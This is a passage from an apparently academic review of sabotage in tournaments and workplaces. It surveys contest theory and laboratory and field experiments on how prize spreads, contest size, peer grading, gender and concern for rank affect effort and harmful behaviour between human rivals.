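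Chowdhury and Gürtler credit this argument to Yumoto (2003). They add that able people would then be willing to compete, and that contestants would work hard early on to avoid falling behind. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* likewise finds that, while a single prize often equalises everyone's chances, several prizes can direct sabotage toward weaker contestants and so help an organisation select strong ones. However, the weakest contestant may be a newcomer who would become good at the job with a little help, and this design gives colleagues a reason to withhold that help.

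Contests between teams create another reason to sabotage weaker rivals. *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments* (Gürtler, 2005) considers two teams that each have one able member and one less able member. In equilibrium, only the less able members are sabotaged, for two reasons. Effort has diminishing returns, so the team's output falls more when it loses a unit of effort from someone who does little than from someone who does a lot. The members' efforts also complement each other, so output falls most when the smaller contribution shrinks.

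In Gürtler's numerical example, the stronger member contributes 5 units and the weaker member 2. Part of the team's output is the sum of the square roots of these numbers. Removing a unit from the stronger member lowers this part by about 0.24, and removing one from the weaker member lowers it by about 0.41. The other part is proportional to their product, which falls from 10 to 8 if the stronger member loses a unit but to 5 if the weaker one does. But if a team's output were just the sum of what its members produced, as in a sales team whose members work separately, a saboteur would not care which of them to harm.

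In a knockout tournament, a contestant may want to influence a match between two others. Amegashie and Runkel (2005), in *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, study four players who differ in how much they value winning. In one version, the strongest meets the third-strongest in one semi-final, and the second-strongest meets the weakest in the other. The strongest player would rather face the weakest in the final and can spend resources to help that player beforehand. Amegashie and Runkel call this indirect sabotage because it is meant to eliminate the second-strongest player.

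If the players' valuations are equally spaced, with a gap of x, the strongest player spends x/4 on this support. The weakest player then wins the semi-final about 71 percent of the time. Net of that spending, the strongest player can expect about 1.46x from the tournament, compared with x if nobody interferes. Players compete harder in the semi-finals, but effort in the final drops by more, so total effort falls. None of this happens if the two strongest players meet in the same semi-final, so the organiser of a knockout can remove this incentive through the draw, but the final will then lack one of the two best players.

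A knockout tournament can slightly favour contestants who refuse to sabotage, contrary to the worry that it will promote the best saboteur. Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, analyses a knockout between four equally able people, two of whom never sabotage. Each of these two meets a willing saboteur in the semi-final. In one numerical example, the chance that one of the two refusers wins the tournament is 53.4 percent. Finalists have equal chances whether or not they sabotage, but a saboteur also bears the cost of the sabotage. Reaching the final is therefore worth more to a refuser, who works harder to get there. The advantage is small, at about half a percentage point in Klunover's other example.

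### Whether larger contests dilute sabotage

One more sale helps Ana against all her rivals, but spoiling one of Ben's sales helps her only against Ben, and Carla benefits too without doing anything. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, argued that this benefit to bystanders makes sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, to be expected in contests with few participants. As the number of contestants grows, each has more reason to work and leave the sabotage to others.

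Suppose five equally able people compete for the shop's prize of 10. To win, Ana has to beat the best of the other four. An extra sale helps her whichever rival that is, while spoiling one of Ben's sales helps only if Ben is the best of the four, which happens a quarter of the time. Harm to one rival is therefore worth a quarter as much as effort, and with n contestants the fraction is 1/(n − 1). The same factor appears in Münster's equations.

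If luck is uniformly distributed over a range of width 10, an extra unit of effort raises Ana's chance of winning by 10 percentage points however many contestants there are, so she still exerts 1 unit of effort. But a unit of harm to one rival is now worth 0.25 to her, down from 1.

How much a larger contest reduces the damage to each contestant depends on the cost of spreading harm across several people. Suppose the cost is separate for each victim, so that harming Ben by s costs Ana k·s²/2 regardless of what she does to the others. If k is 2, she sabotages each of her four rivals by 0.125 units, a quarter of what she did to Ben when he was her only rival. But four people are now sabotaging Ben, so he loses 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 units, the same as before.

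Now suppose the cost depends on Ana's total sabotage. She stops when her total reaches 0.125, which she divides among her four rivals. All five contestants do the same, so each loses 0.125 on average, three-quarters less than before.

A third possibility is that one act of sabotage harms every rival at once. If one unit takes a sale from each rival, it improves Ana's position as much as a sale of her own, however many rivals she has. She therefore does 0.5 units of sabotage, as in the two-person contest, and so does everyone else. With five contestants, each loses 2 sales to sabotage by the other four, which is more than each makes.

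| Number of contestants | Loss per person if each victim has a separate cost | Loss per person if cost depends on total harm | Loss per person if each act harms all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 4.5 |

Each of these cases could arise in the shop. If the main danger is getting caught, Ana may be safer hiding one message from each of four colleagues than four from the same person. This is close to the case of separate costs. If her main constraint is time, total harm is what matters. If she copies the shared customer list and then deletes it, she harms everyone at once.

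Effort is the same at every contest size because luck is evenly spread. If luck followed a bell curve and the prize stayed the same, effort would be about 18 percent lower with five contestants than with two. Sabotage would fall by the same proportion, in addition to any reduction from dilution.

Dilution reduces sabotage more if people are reluctant to do any harm at all. Suppose each unit of sabotage again carries an extra cost of 0.3. Against a single rival, Ana still does 0.35 units. In a contest of five, harming any one rival is worth 0.25 to her, which is less than the extra cost, so she harms nobody, even if each victim has a separate cost. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that simulations of Amegashie's model, in which contestants raise each other's cost of effort, also produce no sabotage in large contests.

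The incentive to sabotage a rival depends on how many contestants have a real chance of winning. If three of the five have no chance, Ana and Ben are effectively in a two-person contest, and harming Ben is again worth as much to Ana as working. An owner therefore won't reduce sabotage between the two favourites by adding weak candidates.

There is little direct evidence on dilution. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2008 experiment in which Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the size of a tournament and found no effect on sabotage. This result is consistent with Konrad's argument, because each act of sabotage in the experiment lowered the output of all the saboteur's opponents, so there were no bystanders to benefit and dilution could not occur. In the corresponding case of the shop example, the theory also predicts that each person chooses the same amount of sabotage whatever the size of the contest.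 A test of dilution would have to let subjects choose which opponent to sabotage.

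## Laboratory tournaments with prizes

People who sabotage a colleague usually hide it, and firms keep few records of the cases they discover. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, this is why field studies of sabotage hardly exist outside sport. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set up a small tournament, give the contestants a way to harm each other, and measure how much they use it. The experimenter can also change only the prize, which an employer can seldom do.

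### Chosen numbers and real work

In the simplest experiments, each participant chooses one number to represent effort and another to represent sabotage, and pays for both out of their earnings. Because the experimenter sets the costs, theory predicts exactly which numbers a self-interested person would choose. But choosing a number isn't tiring like real work, and lowering a stranger's number may feel quite different from ruining an hour of their work.

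In a real-effort experiment, participants do an actual task, such as stuffing envelopes. They can get bored or careless, or resent someone who is faster. The experimenter doesn't know how hard each person finds the task, so theory predicts whether people will work more or less, but not by how much. Some experiments combine real work with sabotage that participants choose as a number.

### Larger prizes and more sabotage

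In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009; published version 2011), Harbring and Irlenbusch tested the theory on 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt. They divided the students into groups of one employer and three workers, which stayed together for 30 rounds.

In each round, the employer first chose a total wage bill of 300 or 600 talers, the experiment's currency, and a prize spread of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192. With the lower wage bill, equal pay gave each worker 100 talers, while the largest spread gave the winner 228 and each loser 36. After seeing the offer, the workers chose effort e between 0 and 100 and sabotage s between 0 and 50. Effort cost them e²/70 and sabotage s²/20. Each unit of sabotage took one unit of output from each of the two rivals, and luck added or removed up to 60 units. The employer earned 3 talers for every unit the workers produced, less 30 percent of the wage bill.

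Luck therefore has a range of width 120, so one more unit of effort or sabotage raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120. With a prize spread of W, it is worth W/120. One more unit of effort costs about e/35 and one more unit of sabotage about s/10, so theory predicts

e = 35W/120 and s = 10W/120.

Under equal pay, W is zero, and a self-interested worker would neither work nor do harm. The table compares the predicted increases over equal pay with those Harbring and Irlenbusch estimated from 3,699 decisions.

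| Prize spread | Effort: predicted | Effort: observed | Sabotage: predicted | Sabotage: observed | Output: predicted | Output: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | −1.5 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 | 18 | 4.9 |
| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 | 24 | 4.7 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread, though less steeply than theory predicts. Moving from equal pay to the smallest spread produced more than half of the increase in sabotage seen at the largest spread, but only a third of the increase in effort.

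As a result, the prizes did little for the employer. Under the largest prize spread, each worker made 20.9 more units of effort than under equal pay, but extra sabotage by two rivals removed about 16 of them. The remaining gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although output rose slightly with the prize when all the spreads are considered together.

The employers chose the spreads themselves, so groups with large spreads may have differed from the others in some other way. For instance, an employer disappointed by one round may have offered a larger prize in the next. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005), in *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection*, had already run some tournaments that avoided this problem because participants had no say over the prizes. Amegashie's overview reports that effort and sabotage both increased with the winner's prize.

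In the earlier experiment, however, a larger winner's prize also meant higher total pay, so either could have caused the increase. The later experiment varied them separately. When an employer doubled the wage bill but kept the spread the same, workers made 8.9 more units of effort and did about as much sabotage as before. Harbring and Irlenbusch interpret the extra effort as a way of returning the employer's generosity. A worker could also have returned it by sabotaging less, but that would have lowered the worker's own chance of winning.

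The effect of the spread also appears when people do real work. *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010) used a real-effort task, and Amegashie's overview lists it among four studies in which a wider spread led to more sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch ran the other three, so the four studies come from only two teams. Falk, Fehr and Huffman (2008) used a different design and also found less sabotage when spreads were small.

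### Harm that earns nothing

The workers in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment also sabotaged each other when they had nothing to gain. They chose 5.7 units of sabotage on average under equal pay, compared with 11.0 when there was a prize, so perhaps half of the sabotage in the tournaments was not an attempt to win.

One likely reason is that the experimenters offered people the option. Asking for a number between 0 and 50 encourages people to enter one above zero, and 5.7 units of sabotage cost less than one cent. Some participants may have been curious to see what would happen. Sabotage fell by about 2.4 units between the first round and the last, which would fit with curiosity wearing off. Offering the option inflates the total amount of sabotage, but it cannot explain why people did more when the prize was larger, because the experimenters asked for a number in every case.

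Critics also worry that neutral wording may hide the fact that an action is wrong. The instructions in the main version of the experiment referred only to "A" and "B". In another version, which 12 groups played, the instructions described an employer and employees who chose how much to work and how much to "sabotage". With this wording, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 units.

Most of this fall came under equal pay, where sabotage earned nothing. There it dropped from 5.7 to 2.3 units, while in the tournaments it dropped only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Neutral wording therefore seems to make people look more destructive than they are, but if anything it understates the effect of prizes. A prize raised average sabotage by 5.3 units under the neutral wording and by 7.6 under the other. The second version changed several words at once, however, so the word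 "sabotage" may not explain the whole difference.

The stakes were small too. At 200 talers to the euro, the largest prize spread was worth 96 cents a round. It is hard to know whether larger stakes would bring more sabotage or less. A real promotion is worth far more, which strengthens the motive, but a real saboteur may lose a job and a reputation, and nobody in this experiment could be fired or identified. In the shop example, the prize raises gW, the value of one more unit of harm, and the fear of being caught raises c, the extra cost of doing it. Both are larger outside the laboratory, and sabotage depends on the difference between them. These experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes sabotage rise or fall than about how common it is at work.

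### Employers' choices and repeated contact

In theory, an employer in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment should choose the largest spread and the lower wage bill, because predicted output rises with the spread even after accounting for sabotage. Most employers did not. With neutral wording, employers chose a tournament 59 percent of the time, equal pay 29 percent of the time, and no contract in the remaining rounds. Without the option of sabotage, they chose tournaments about 85 percent of the time, and the largest spread with the lower wage bill became the most common contract.

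Falk, Fehr and Huffman, whose experiment Harbring and Irlenbusch describe, gave employers a similar choice of prize spread. Two workers competed, and each could either leave the other alone or destroy the other's entire output. The possibility of sabotage led employers to choose smaller spreads, because workers sabotaged less often when the spread was small. The two experiments agree, although Harbring and Irlenbusch's workers could sabotage in small units. Larger spreads also added little to output in Harbring and Irlenbusch's groups, so the employers' caution made sense. Employers could notice this because everyone in a group saw each worker's output after every round.

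Letting someone set the prizes may itself increase sabotage. According to Amegashie's overview, workers in Harbring and Irlenbusch's 2005 experiment sabotaged each other more when an employer chose the prizes than when nobody in the group did. The workers may have resented the employer's offers, but the comparison cannot show their motive.

In another 12 groups of the later experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch let the employer and the workers send text messages to the whole group. Employers then chose equal pay 60 percent of the time, and almost half of all contracts combined it with the higher wage bill. Sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4 units and effort rose from 34.3 to 43.6, so average output rose from 15.4 to 34.7. Groups had in effect agreed to exchange generous equal pay for hard work. The improvements in effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when a worker who broke the agreement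 had no future pay to lose.

Vandegrift and Yavas compared people who faced the same opponent in every tournament with people who changed opponents. Those with a constant opponent sabotaged less often, but they did more of it each time and used it far less effectively.

People who kept the same opponent also performed worse at the task, because the less able among them did poorly. Someone who keeps losing to the same stronger rival may see little point in trying, but may have some hope of beating a new one. If so, the less able participants tried less because they were outmatched, not because they feared sabotage.

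### When rivals grade each other

Participants can also harm each other by lying about what they see. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm allowed this in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2007). Both that paper and its published version (2010) conclude that tournaments raise effort only if rivals cannot influence the result in this way.

Carpenter and colleagues had 160 students, in sessions of eight, spend half an hour preparing letters. The students filled in names and addresses on a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside. Each letter took 60 to 90 seconds. Afterwards, each student counted the envelopes in the other students' boxes and rated the quality of one envelope per box on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. To find out who had been honest, the experimenters later hired a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result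 to count and rate all the envelopes.

One group of students earned a piece rate of $1 per envelope, multiplied by the quality rating. A second group earned the same piece rate and could win a $25 bonus for the highest quality-adjusted output in the room, and only the supervisor's assessment counted. A third group could also win the bonus, but the experimenters used the average of the supervisor's and the seven rivals' assessments to calculate piece-rate pay and determine the winner. A fourth group earned only the piece rate, based on everyone's assessments. This group behaved much like the first, so the table combines the two.

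| Average per person | Piece rate | Bonus, only the supervisor's grades count | Bonus, rivals' grades count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes made | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Quality-adjusted output, according to the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Quality-adjusted output, according to rivals | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output by about one envelope when rivals' grades had no effect on pay. When the grades did affect pay, people made about two and a half fewer envelopes than in the other tournament, and fewer than people who earned only a piece rate. The quality of the envelopes also fell.

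Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to the discouragement effect. Crowding out cannot be the reason, because the students graded each other only after they had finished working, when sabotage could no longer take time away from the envelopes. The quality rating a rival gave also multiplied a student's envelope count, so a student who expected low ratings would earn less from each extra envelope, as in the model where sabotage divides output.

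A survey at the end of each session asked participants whether they had expected the others to report their output correctly. Across all the pay schemes, 88 percent said yes, but only 60 percent did when there was a bonus and rivals' grades counted. People who expected honest reports produced about 4.7 more quality-adjusted envelopes than people who didn't. Once Carpenter and colleagues controlled for these expectations, the drop in output from letting rivals' grades count disappeared.

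The survey is weaker evidence than the difference in output between the pay schemes. The students answered it after they had seen and graded everyone's work, and someone who had worked slowly or carelessly may have had other reasons to expect a low mark. But Gürtler, Münster and Nieken's experiment on early leaders used a very different design and suggests the same conclusion.

The students lied less than self-interest would suggest. Anyone who cared only about winning would have reported zero envelopes for every rival, since doing so carried no penalty. Only 9 of the roughly 280 reports in the tournament where rivals' grades counted were zero. Just under half of the counts in that tournament were accurate, compared with almost 80 percent under the piece rate.

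Low quality ratings were more common than false counts, probably because a low rating is easier to justify. Contestants rated rivals who had made the same number of envelopes as they had about 0.19 lower on average than the letter carrier did. They systematically undercounted only the output of rivals who had made more envelopes than they had. This undercounting pattern fits the theory of targeting, as does a 2007 experiment by Harbring and colleagues in which able contestants sabotaged each other more than they sabotaged weaker ones.

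These results partly address the complaint that experimenters give people the option to sabotage. Carpenter and colleagues asked students for a count and a rating, but didn't ask them to choose an amount of harm, so students had to decide for themselves to give a false answer.

Students also marked each other down when it could not help them. In the tournament where only the supervisor's grades counted, they credited each other with almost one envelope less than the letter carrier did, though the difference is barely statistically significant. Carpenter and colleagues suggest an emotional, perhaps unconscious, response to competition. They estimate that this could account for 47 percent of the marking down in the tournament where the students' grades counted. Marking down isn't sabotage when the grades don't affect anyone's standing, but an observer who saw only the low grades might mistake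 it for sabotage.

The bonus was expensive even without dishonest grading. In a session of eight people, it produced about 9.4 more quality-adjusted envelopes, for which the employer would pay a $25 bonus and about $9.40 in piece rates. To break even, the employer would need each additional envelope to be worth about $3.67, compared with the piece rate of $1.

Scientists also judge their rivals' work when they review papers for journals. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) studied this in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, using a game in which people make artworks and review each other's. In an article for The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, Balietti describes the game as a simplified version of scientific publishing and says that 144 people played it in the laboratory. Competition made the artworks more innovative and more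 diverse, but it also made reviews less fair and reviewers less likely to agree with each other.

Times Higher Education reported that participants marked down their rivals to improve their own chances. Competition also led to more rejections without improving the quality of the accepted art. Honest reviewers might become stricter when there is more to win, so more rejections alone would not be evidence of sabotage, but stricter honest reviewers should have accepted better work. Balietti thought the most likely explanation was that strategic reviewers had penalised good pieces.

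The gain in originality is a reason not to judge competition by its effect on reviews alone. The envelope experiment left little room for such a gain because addressing envelopes takes little originality.

### Men, women and the sabotage they expect

Experiments agree more about what encourages sabotage than about who commits it. In *Gender differences in competition and sabotage*, Dato and Nieken (2014) ran a two-person tournament with a real-effort task. Men and women performed equally well, but men chose significantly more sabotage. The men won more often as a result but did not earn more, presumably because they had to pay for the sabotage.

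Dato and Nieken (2018), in *Gender Differences in Sabotage*, tested whether men sabotage more because they expect more sabotage from their opponents. Men might also sabotage more because they care more about winning or less about the person they harm. In each of five rounds, 384 people spent five minutes using a code to turn words into numbers, facing a different opponent each time. The winner received 300 talers and the loser 120. After working, each person could remove up to 70 points from the opponent's score. Removing 10 points cost about 4 talers, but removing all 70 cost 200, more than the 180-taler difference between the prizes.

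In the first version of the experiment, people knew only their own score when they chose how much to sabotage. In the second, they also knew their opponent's. Men sabotaged more than women in both versions, so uncertainty about the opponent's ability did not explain the gap. Men also expected to suffer more sabotage than women did.

Dato and Nieken then varied what participants knew about their opponent's sabotage. In one version, they showed participants how much sabotage earlier players had chosen in a similar position. Men's and women's expectations became similar, and so did their sabotage. In another version, participants stated how much they would sabotage in response to each amount the opponent might choose, so they didn't have to guess the opponent's choice. Again, men and women did not differ systematically.

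Only 96 people took part in each version, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But the gap closed in two different ways, which makes chance a less likely explanation. It also makes sense that expectations matter so much in this contest. Luck decided only ties, so the amount of sabotage a person needed to win depended directly on how much the opponent did, and anyone who expected more sabotage had a practical reason to do more.

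Men also tended to behave worse than women in other experiments, but not consistently. In their review of this work, Dato and Nieken cite Gürtler, Münster and Nieken's experiment with three players, in which men sabotaged significantly more. They also cite a 2015 study by Rigdon and D'Esterre, in which men behaved worse but the difference could be due to chance, and one by Benistant and Villeval (2017), in which the difference appeared only in some conditions. If the gap depends on what people expect of each other, it could plausibly vary with the instructions and the group.

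Contest rules can also change which sex is sabotaged. Leibbrandt and colleagues (2017) studied a quota for women in tournaments where contestants could sabotage their peers. The quota did not encourage women to enter, and those who did enter became targets. Men sabotaged men and women alike, but women mainly sabotaged other women, which is expected if a quota makes them rivals for the same reserved prize.

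## Sabotage for rank alone, without a prize

In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, workers sabotaged each other under equal pay, and some of them may have just wanted to come out ahead. If people value rank for itself, abolishing the prize removes only part of the reason for sabotage.

### An experiment with flat pay

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, tested this on 585 students in Rennes and Lyon. The students worked in groups of three for ten periods and changed groups after each one. In each period they were paid one euro regardless of output and had two minutes to turn numbers into letters using a code. Charness and colleagues deliberately chose a dull task and left two magazines in each cubicle for anyone who preferred to read.

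In the baseline version, students saw only their own scores. In the ranking version, they saw all three group members' scores at the end of each period, and members of their later groups could see how often they had come first and last. For some groups, the screen also showed a gold medal for the winner and a donkey hat for whoever came last.

In two further versions, students saw the scores and could then pay to change them. In the sabotage version, they could anonymously remove up to 20 points from each of the others. In the self-promotion version, they could add up to 20 points to their own score. Each point removed or added cost 5 cents, and changing scores could not earn anyone money.

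| Version | Bought points at least once | Bought points in an average period | Average spending by buyers in a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, no medals | 35% | 6.9% | 20 cents |
| Sabotage, with medals | 51% | 13.8% | 26 cents |
| Self-promotion, no medals | 35% | 15.3% | 28 cents |
| Self-promotion, with medals | 41% | 15.2% | 26 cents |

Most buyers did not do this repeatedly, but when they did, they gave up between a fifth and slightly more than a quarter of their wage for the period. Medals and donkey hats increased average sabotage from 0.41 to 1.07 points per period. They did not make people work harder, and in the ranking version people produced somewhat less with them.

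### Output destroyed and work never done

The next table gives average scores in the groups without medals.

| Version | Score from work | Score after purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.15 | – |
| Ranking | 28.84 | – |
| Self-promotion | 28.14 | 28.99 |
| Sabotage | 25.51 | 25.09 |

Seeing the ranking raised output by about a quarter. When people could also sabotage each other, the final score was 3.75 points lower than with the ranking alone. Sabotage destroyed only 0.42 of those points, and the other 3.33, almost nine-tenths of the loss, came from people doing less work.

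Charness and colleagues conclude that sabotage completely offset the benefit of the ranking. The averages suggest that about a third of the benefit survived, but the remaining difference from the baseline is at best marginally significant.

Discouragement is a more likely explanation for the missing work than crowding out, which is ruled out because people paid for sabotage with money after they had finished decoding. Each point that a person lost to sabotage lowered their output in the next period by about a quarter of a point. People who never sabotaged anyone also produced less, even in periods when nobody sabotaged them. Charness and colleagues see this as a sign that a hostile environment demotivates people. But someone who doesn't care about rank has little reason either to sabotage or to work hard for a flat wage, so these people may have produced less partly because they cared less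 about rank.

Fear of losing points may not be the whole explanation either. When people were only ranked, they did no work in just 0.6 percent of cases. This rose to 8.2 percent when they could sabotage each other, but also to 6.2 percent when they could only inflate their own scores, which takes no points from anyone. Perhaps people value first place less if others can buy it.

### Rank, envy and revenge

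Charness and colleagues did not test how much people sabotage each other when they cannot see the ranking, and so cannot see any effect on their own place. The best evidence of the participants' motives is therefore whom they chose to harm.

People in second place mostly sabotaged the person in first, and people in third place mostly sabotaged the person in second. Sabotage was also more common between people with equal scores. Someone who just enjoyed destroying points would have had no reason to choose victims this way. Some of the sabotage looks like revenge, since people who had lost points in one period sabotaged more in the next, even though they were facing different people.

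The popularity of self-promotion also suggests that people wanted rank, because inflating one's own score destroys nothing. An added point helps against both rivals, while a point of sabotage hurts only one, so a person who cares about rank should usually prefer to add points. In the groups without medals, people bought points for themselves about twice as often as they bought sabotage, but nobody had both options. A better test would offer both to the same people at the same price, because those who enjoy doing harm would still choose sabotage.

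Envy is a different motive from wanting to be first. According to *Envy and Compassion in Tournaments* (Grund and Sliwka, 2002), contestants in Matthias Kräkel's 2000 model care only about avoiding relative deprivation, the feeling of having less than others. In Grund and Sliwka's own model, published in 2005, people also care about their own pay. Envy lowers a person's utility by α for each unit they earn less than a colleague, and compassion lowers it by β for each unit they earn more.

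In the shop example, losing to Ben would cost Ana the prize spread W and another αW in envy, while winning would cost her βW in compassion. Winning instead of losing is therefore worth W(1 + α − β) to her, and she chooses

e = gW(1 + α − β) and s = gW(1 + α − β)/k.

People usually dislike being behind more than they dislike being ahead, so α is larger than β, and envy increases both effort and sabotage. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, both rise by 30 percent. Effort and sabotage rise further if people are spiteful and enjoy earning more than a colleague, which makes β negative. Grund and Sliwka expect these feelings to be stronger when the winner becomes the loser's boss than when the winner moves to another department.

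Envy of this kind cannot explain sabotage under flat pay, because its effect is proportional to the prize spread W, which is then zero. The students in Rennes and Lyon all received the same wage, so if they were envious, they must have envied each other's scores.

The size of the leads people attacked could show whether they disliked the gap in scores or cared only about their rank. A person who dislikes the gap gains from every point removed, even if the rival stays ahead. A person who cares only about rank should pay to remove just enough points to overtake the rival, or none. At 5 cents a point, someone who values a better rank at 20 cents would overturn a lead of three points but ignore a lead of ten. The sabotage between people with equal scores suggests that dislike of being behind is not the only motive.

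### Pleasure in destruction

Some people harm others even when no ranking is on display. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, students could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, which neither cost nor earned them anything. Abbink and Sadrieh call this the joy-of-destruction game.

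When partners could see who was responsible, students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of their decisions. The rate was 39.4 percent in another version, where a random draw also destroyed some of each person's earnings, so a partner usually couldn't tell how much of the damage was deliberate.

Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this to a pleasure in being nasty, but they acknowledge that some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do so too. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review later experiments that separate the two motives by letting only one player do harm. In a 2014 game by Abbink and de Haan, a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and prevent the partner from retaliating. The destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players had this power and zero when only one did. Other one-sided experiments in the review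 found rates between 4 and 15.5 percent. These experiments differ in other ways, such as whether destruction cost anything, but they suggest that fear of the partner accounts for much of the harm and that a minority of people do harm without it.

In money-burning experiments, people start with unequal amounts, so envy and a sense of unfairness can also influence what they do. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001), 116 people placed bets in groups of four. Two members of each group, chosen only by alphabetical order, received more money to bet with and an extra gift. Afterwards, each person could pay between 2 and 25 pence for every pound of the others' money they wanted to destroy.

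Of these people, 62.5 percent paid to destroy others' money. The average participant lost almost half of their earnings, and the richest lost the most. Poorer participants destroyed far more of the money that others had received as gifts than of the money they had won by betting, so they were not responding only to the size of the gap. Zizzo and Oswald think that the favoured participants were partly retaliating in advance. One wrote that they had destroyed others' money first because they expected to be "fried by the other players".

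Harm done purely for pleasure is spite, and Chowdhury and Gürtler do not count joy-of-destruction or money-burning games as sabotage. But the motive can be hard to tell from the act. If Ana pays 25 pence to burn a pound of Ben's, the difference between them shifts by 75 pence in her favour. She may have wanted that shift so that she would have more than Ben, or she may have acted out of spite, to see him lose a pound.

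Jeon and Mago argue that anonymity rules out status-seeking in the joy-of-destruction game. Anonymity does prevent people from showing off, but a person can still be privately pleased to have more than a stranger. Abbink and Sadrieh, who take this possibility more seriously, found that students destroyed no more when their own earnings were low. This makes a concern for relative income less likely, though with only 40 students a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

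A clearer test would vary whether sabotage can change anyone's rank. People who want rank should stop when their victim is certain to stay ahead or is already behind, while people who enjoy destruction should continue. Some people probably have both motives, and both may have contributed to the equal-pay sabotage in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment.

### Rank feedback in schools and firms

Outside the laboratory, researchers studying unpaid ranking have mostly measured how hard people work. Charness and colleagues cite a study by Azmat and Iriberri in which feedback on relative performance had a positive effect on high-school students. They also cite a field experiment by Barankay in which salespeople performed worse after learning their rank, apparently because some were demoralised by ranking lower than they had expected. They note that earlier work on ranking under fixed pay did not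 examine sabotage or cheating.

Output can be higher even when people sabotage each other. In one experiment, average output was slightly higher in the sabotage version than in the baseline, so a researcher who compared only those two averages might have concluded that ranking was harmless. Pupils who sit an exam separately, however, have few ways to lower each other's marks, so ranking them may well increase effort without causing sabotage.

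Some later studies measured harm without ranking anyone's work. Jeon and Mago describe one by Hall and Whitt (2024), which examined whether Americans would reduce their political opponents' earnings without gaining anything themselves. Concern for relative status and a desire to punish helped explain why people did so.

### A prize spread that nobody set

To include the value of rank in the two-person model, let R be what coming first is worth to Ana and Ben apart from any money. Winning is then worth W + R, so each of them chooses

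e = g(W + R) and s = g(W + R)/k.

With no prize, they still put in gR units of effort and do gR/k units of sabotage. If R is 2, g is 0.1 and k is 2, as before, each puts in 0.2 units of effort and does 0.1 units of sabotage for rank alone. An owner who knows this can reduce the prize spread from 10 to 8 and get the same effort as in the original example. An owner who overlooks it and offers 10 gets 20 percent more effort and 20 percent more sabotage than expected.

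Equal pay removes W but leaves R. To cancel R, the owner would have to pay the loser more than the winner, and then neither would have a reason to work. The owner can lower R somewhat, for example by not publishing sales figures or not awarding medals. But as Charness and colleagues note, people who work close together may compare themselves even if the firm does nothing to encourage it.

A low value of R can raise effort without causing sabotage. Suppose each unit of harm again carries an extra cost of 0.3. Rank makes a unit of harm worth only 0.2 to Ana, so she does not harm Ben, but she still works a little harder to beat him. This could be why some organisations see only benefits from publishing a ranking.

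The same R has a larger effect when there is also a prize. With a prize spread of 5 and no concern for rank, Ana would do 0.1 units of sabotage. Setting R to 2 doubles this to 0.2, although the same R caused no sabotage under equal pay.

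## Sabotage and withheld help in workplaces

Sabotage at work is hard to study because people hide it, firms seldom record it, and even the victim may blame a bad result on luck. Most cases that become public involve a saboteur who was careless or did a lot of damage, so they are a poor guide to how common sabotage is.

Firms monitor their staff mostly for reasons other than detecting sabotage. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) mention that JP Morgan spent $730 million and hired 2,500 compliance workers, and that about two-thirds of American employers monitor internet connections. Such monitoring does little to reveal whether a salesperson passed on a colleague's messages, so Flory and colleagues set up a workplace where they could detect this kind of harm.

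### Bad numbers left for a rival

The researchers hired 81 people through an online job board in Chicago to raise money for a charity by telephone. Each worked one two-and-a-half-hour shift without knowing that the job was part of an experiment. The callers reported trying to reach 6,573 people in total.

One in three names on each call list was a "warm" contact, who had given to the charity in the past three years. The rest were "cold" contacts from telephone directories. Callers reported pledges from 7.1 percent of the warm contacts and 0.6 percent of the cold ones. The charity also wanted new donors, so callers were told to take the names in order and tick a box for the result of each call. They believed someone on the next shift would call anyone they didn't reach.

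A caller who skipped a cold number still had to tick a box. A false "wrong number" removed the name from the list, which hurt the charity but did not burden the next caller. A false "no answer" left the next caller to waste time on the number, and Flory and colleagues count this as sabotage. A caller could also cross off a warm contact without reaching them, which deprived the next caller of a likely donor. After each shift, Flory and colleagues compared the ticked boxes with the phone records.

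Some callers earned a flat wage. Others had lower base pay and competed for a $20 bonus against a caller on the next shift, who would also take over their list. Another group competed for the same bonus but learned on arrival that their base pay would be higher than advertised.

| | Flat wage | Bonus for beating a rival | Same bonus, higher base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of callers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
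| Base pay for the shift | $30 | $20 | $40 |
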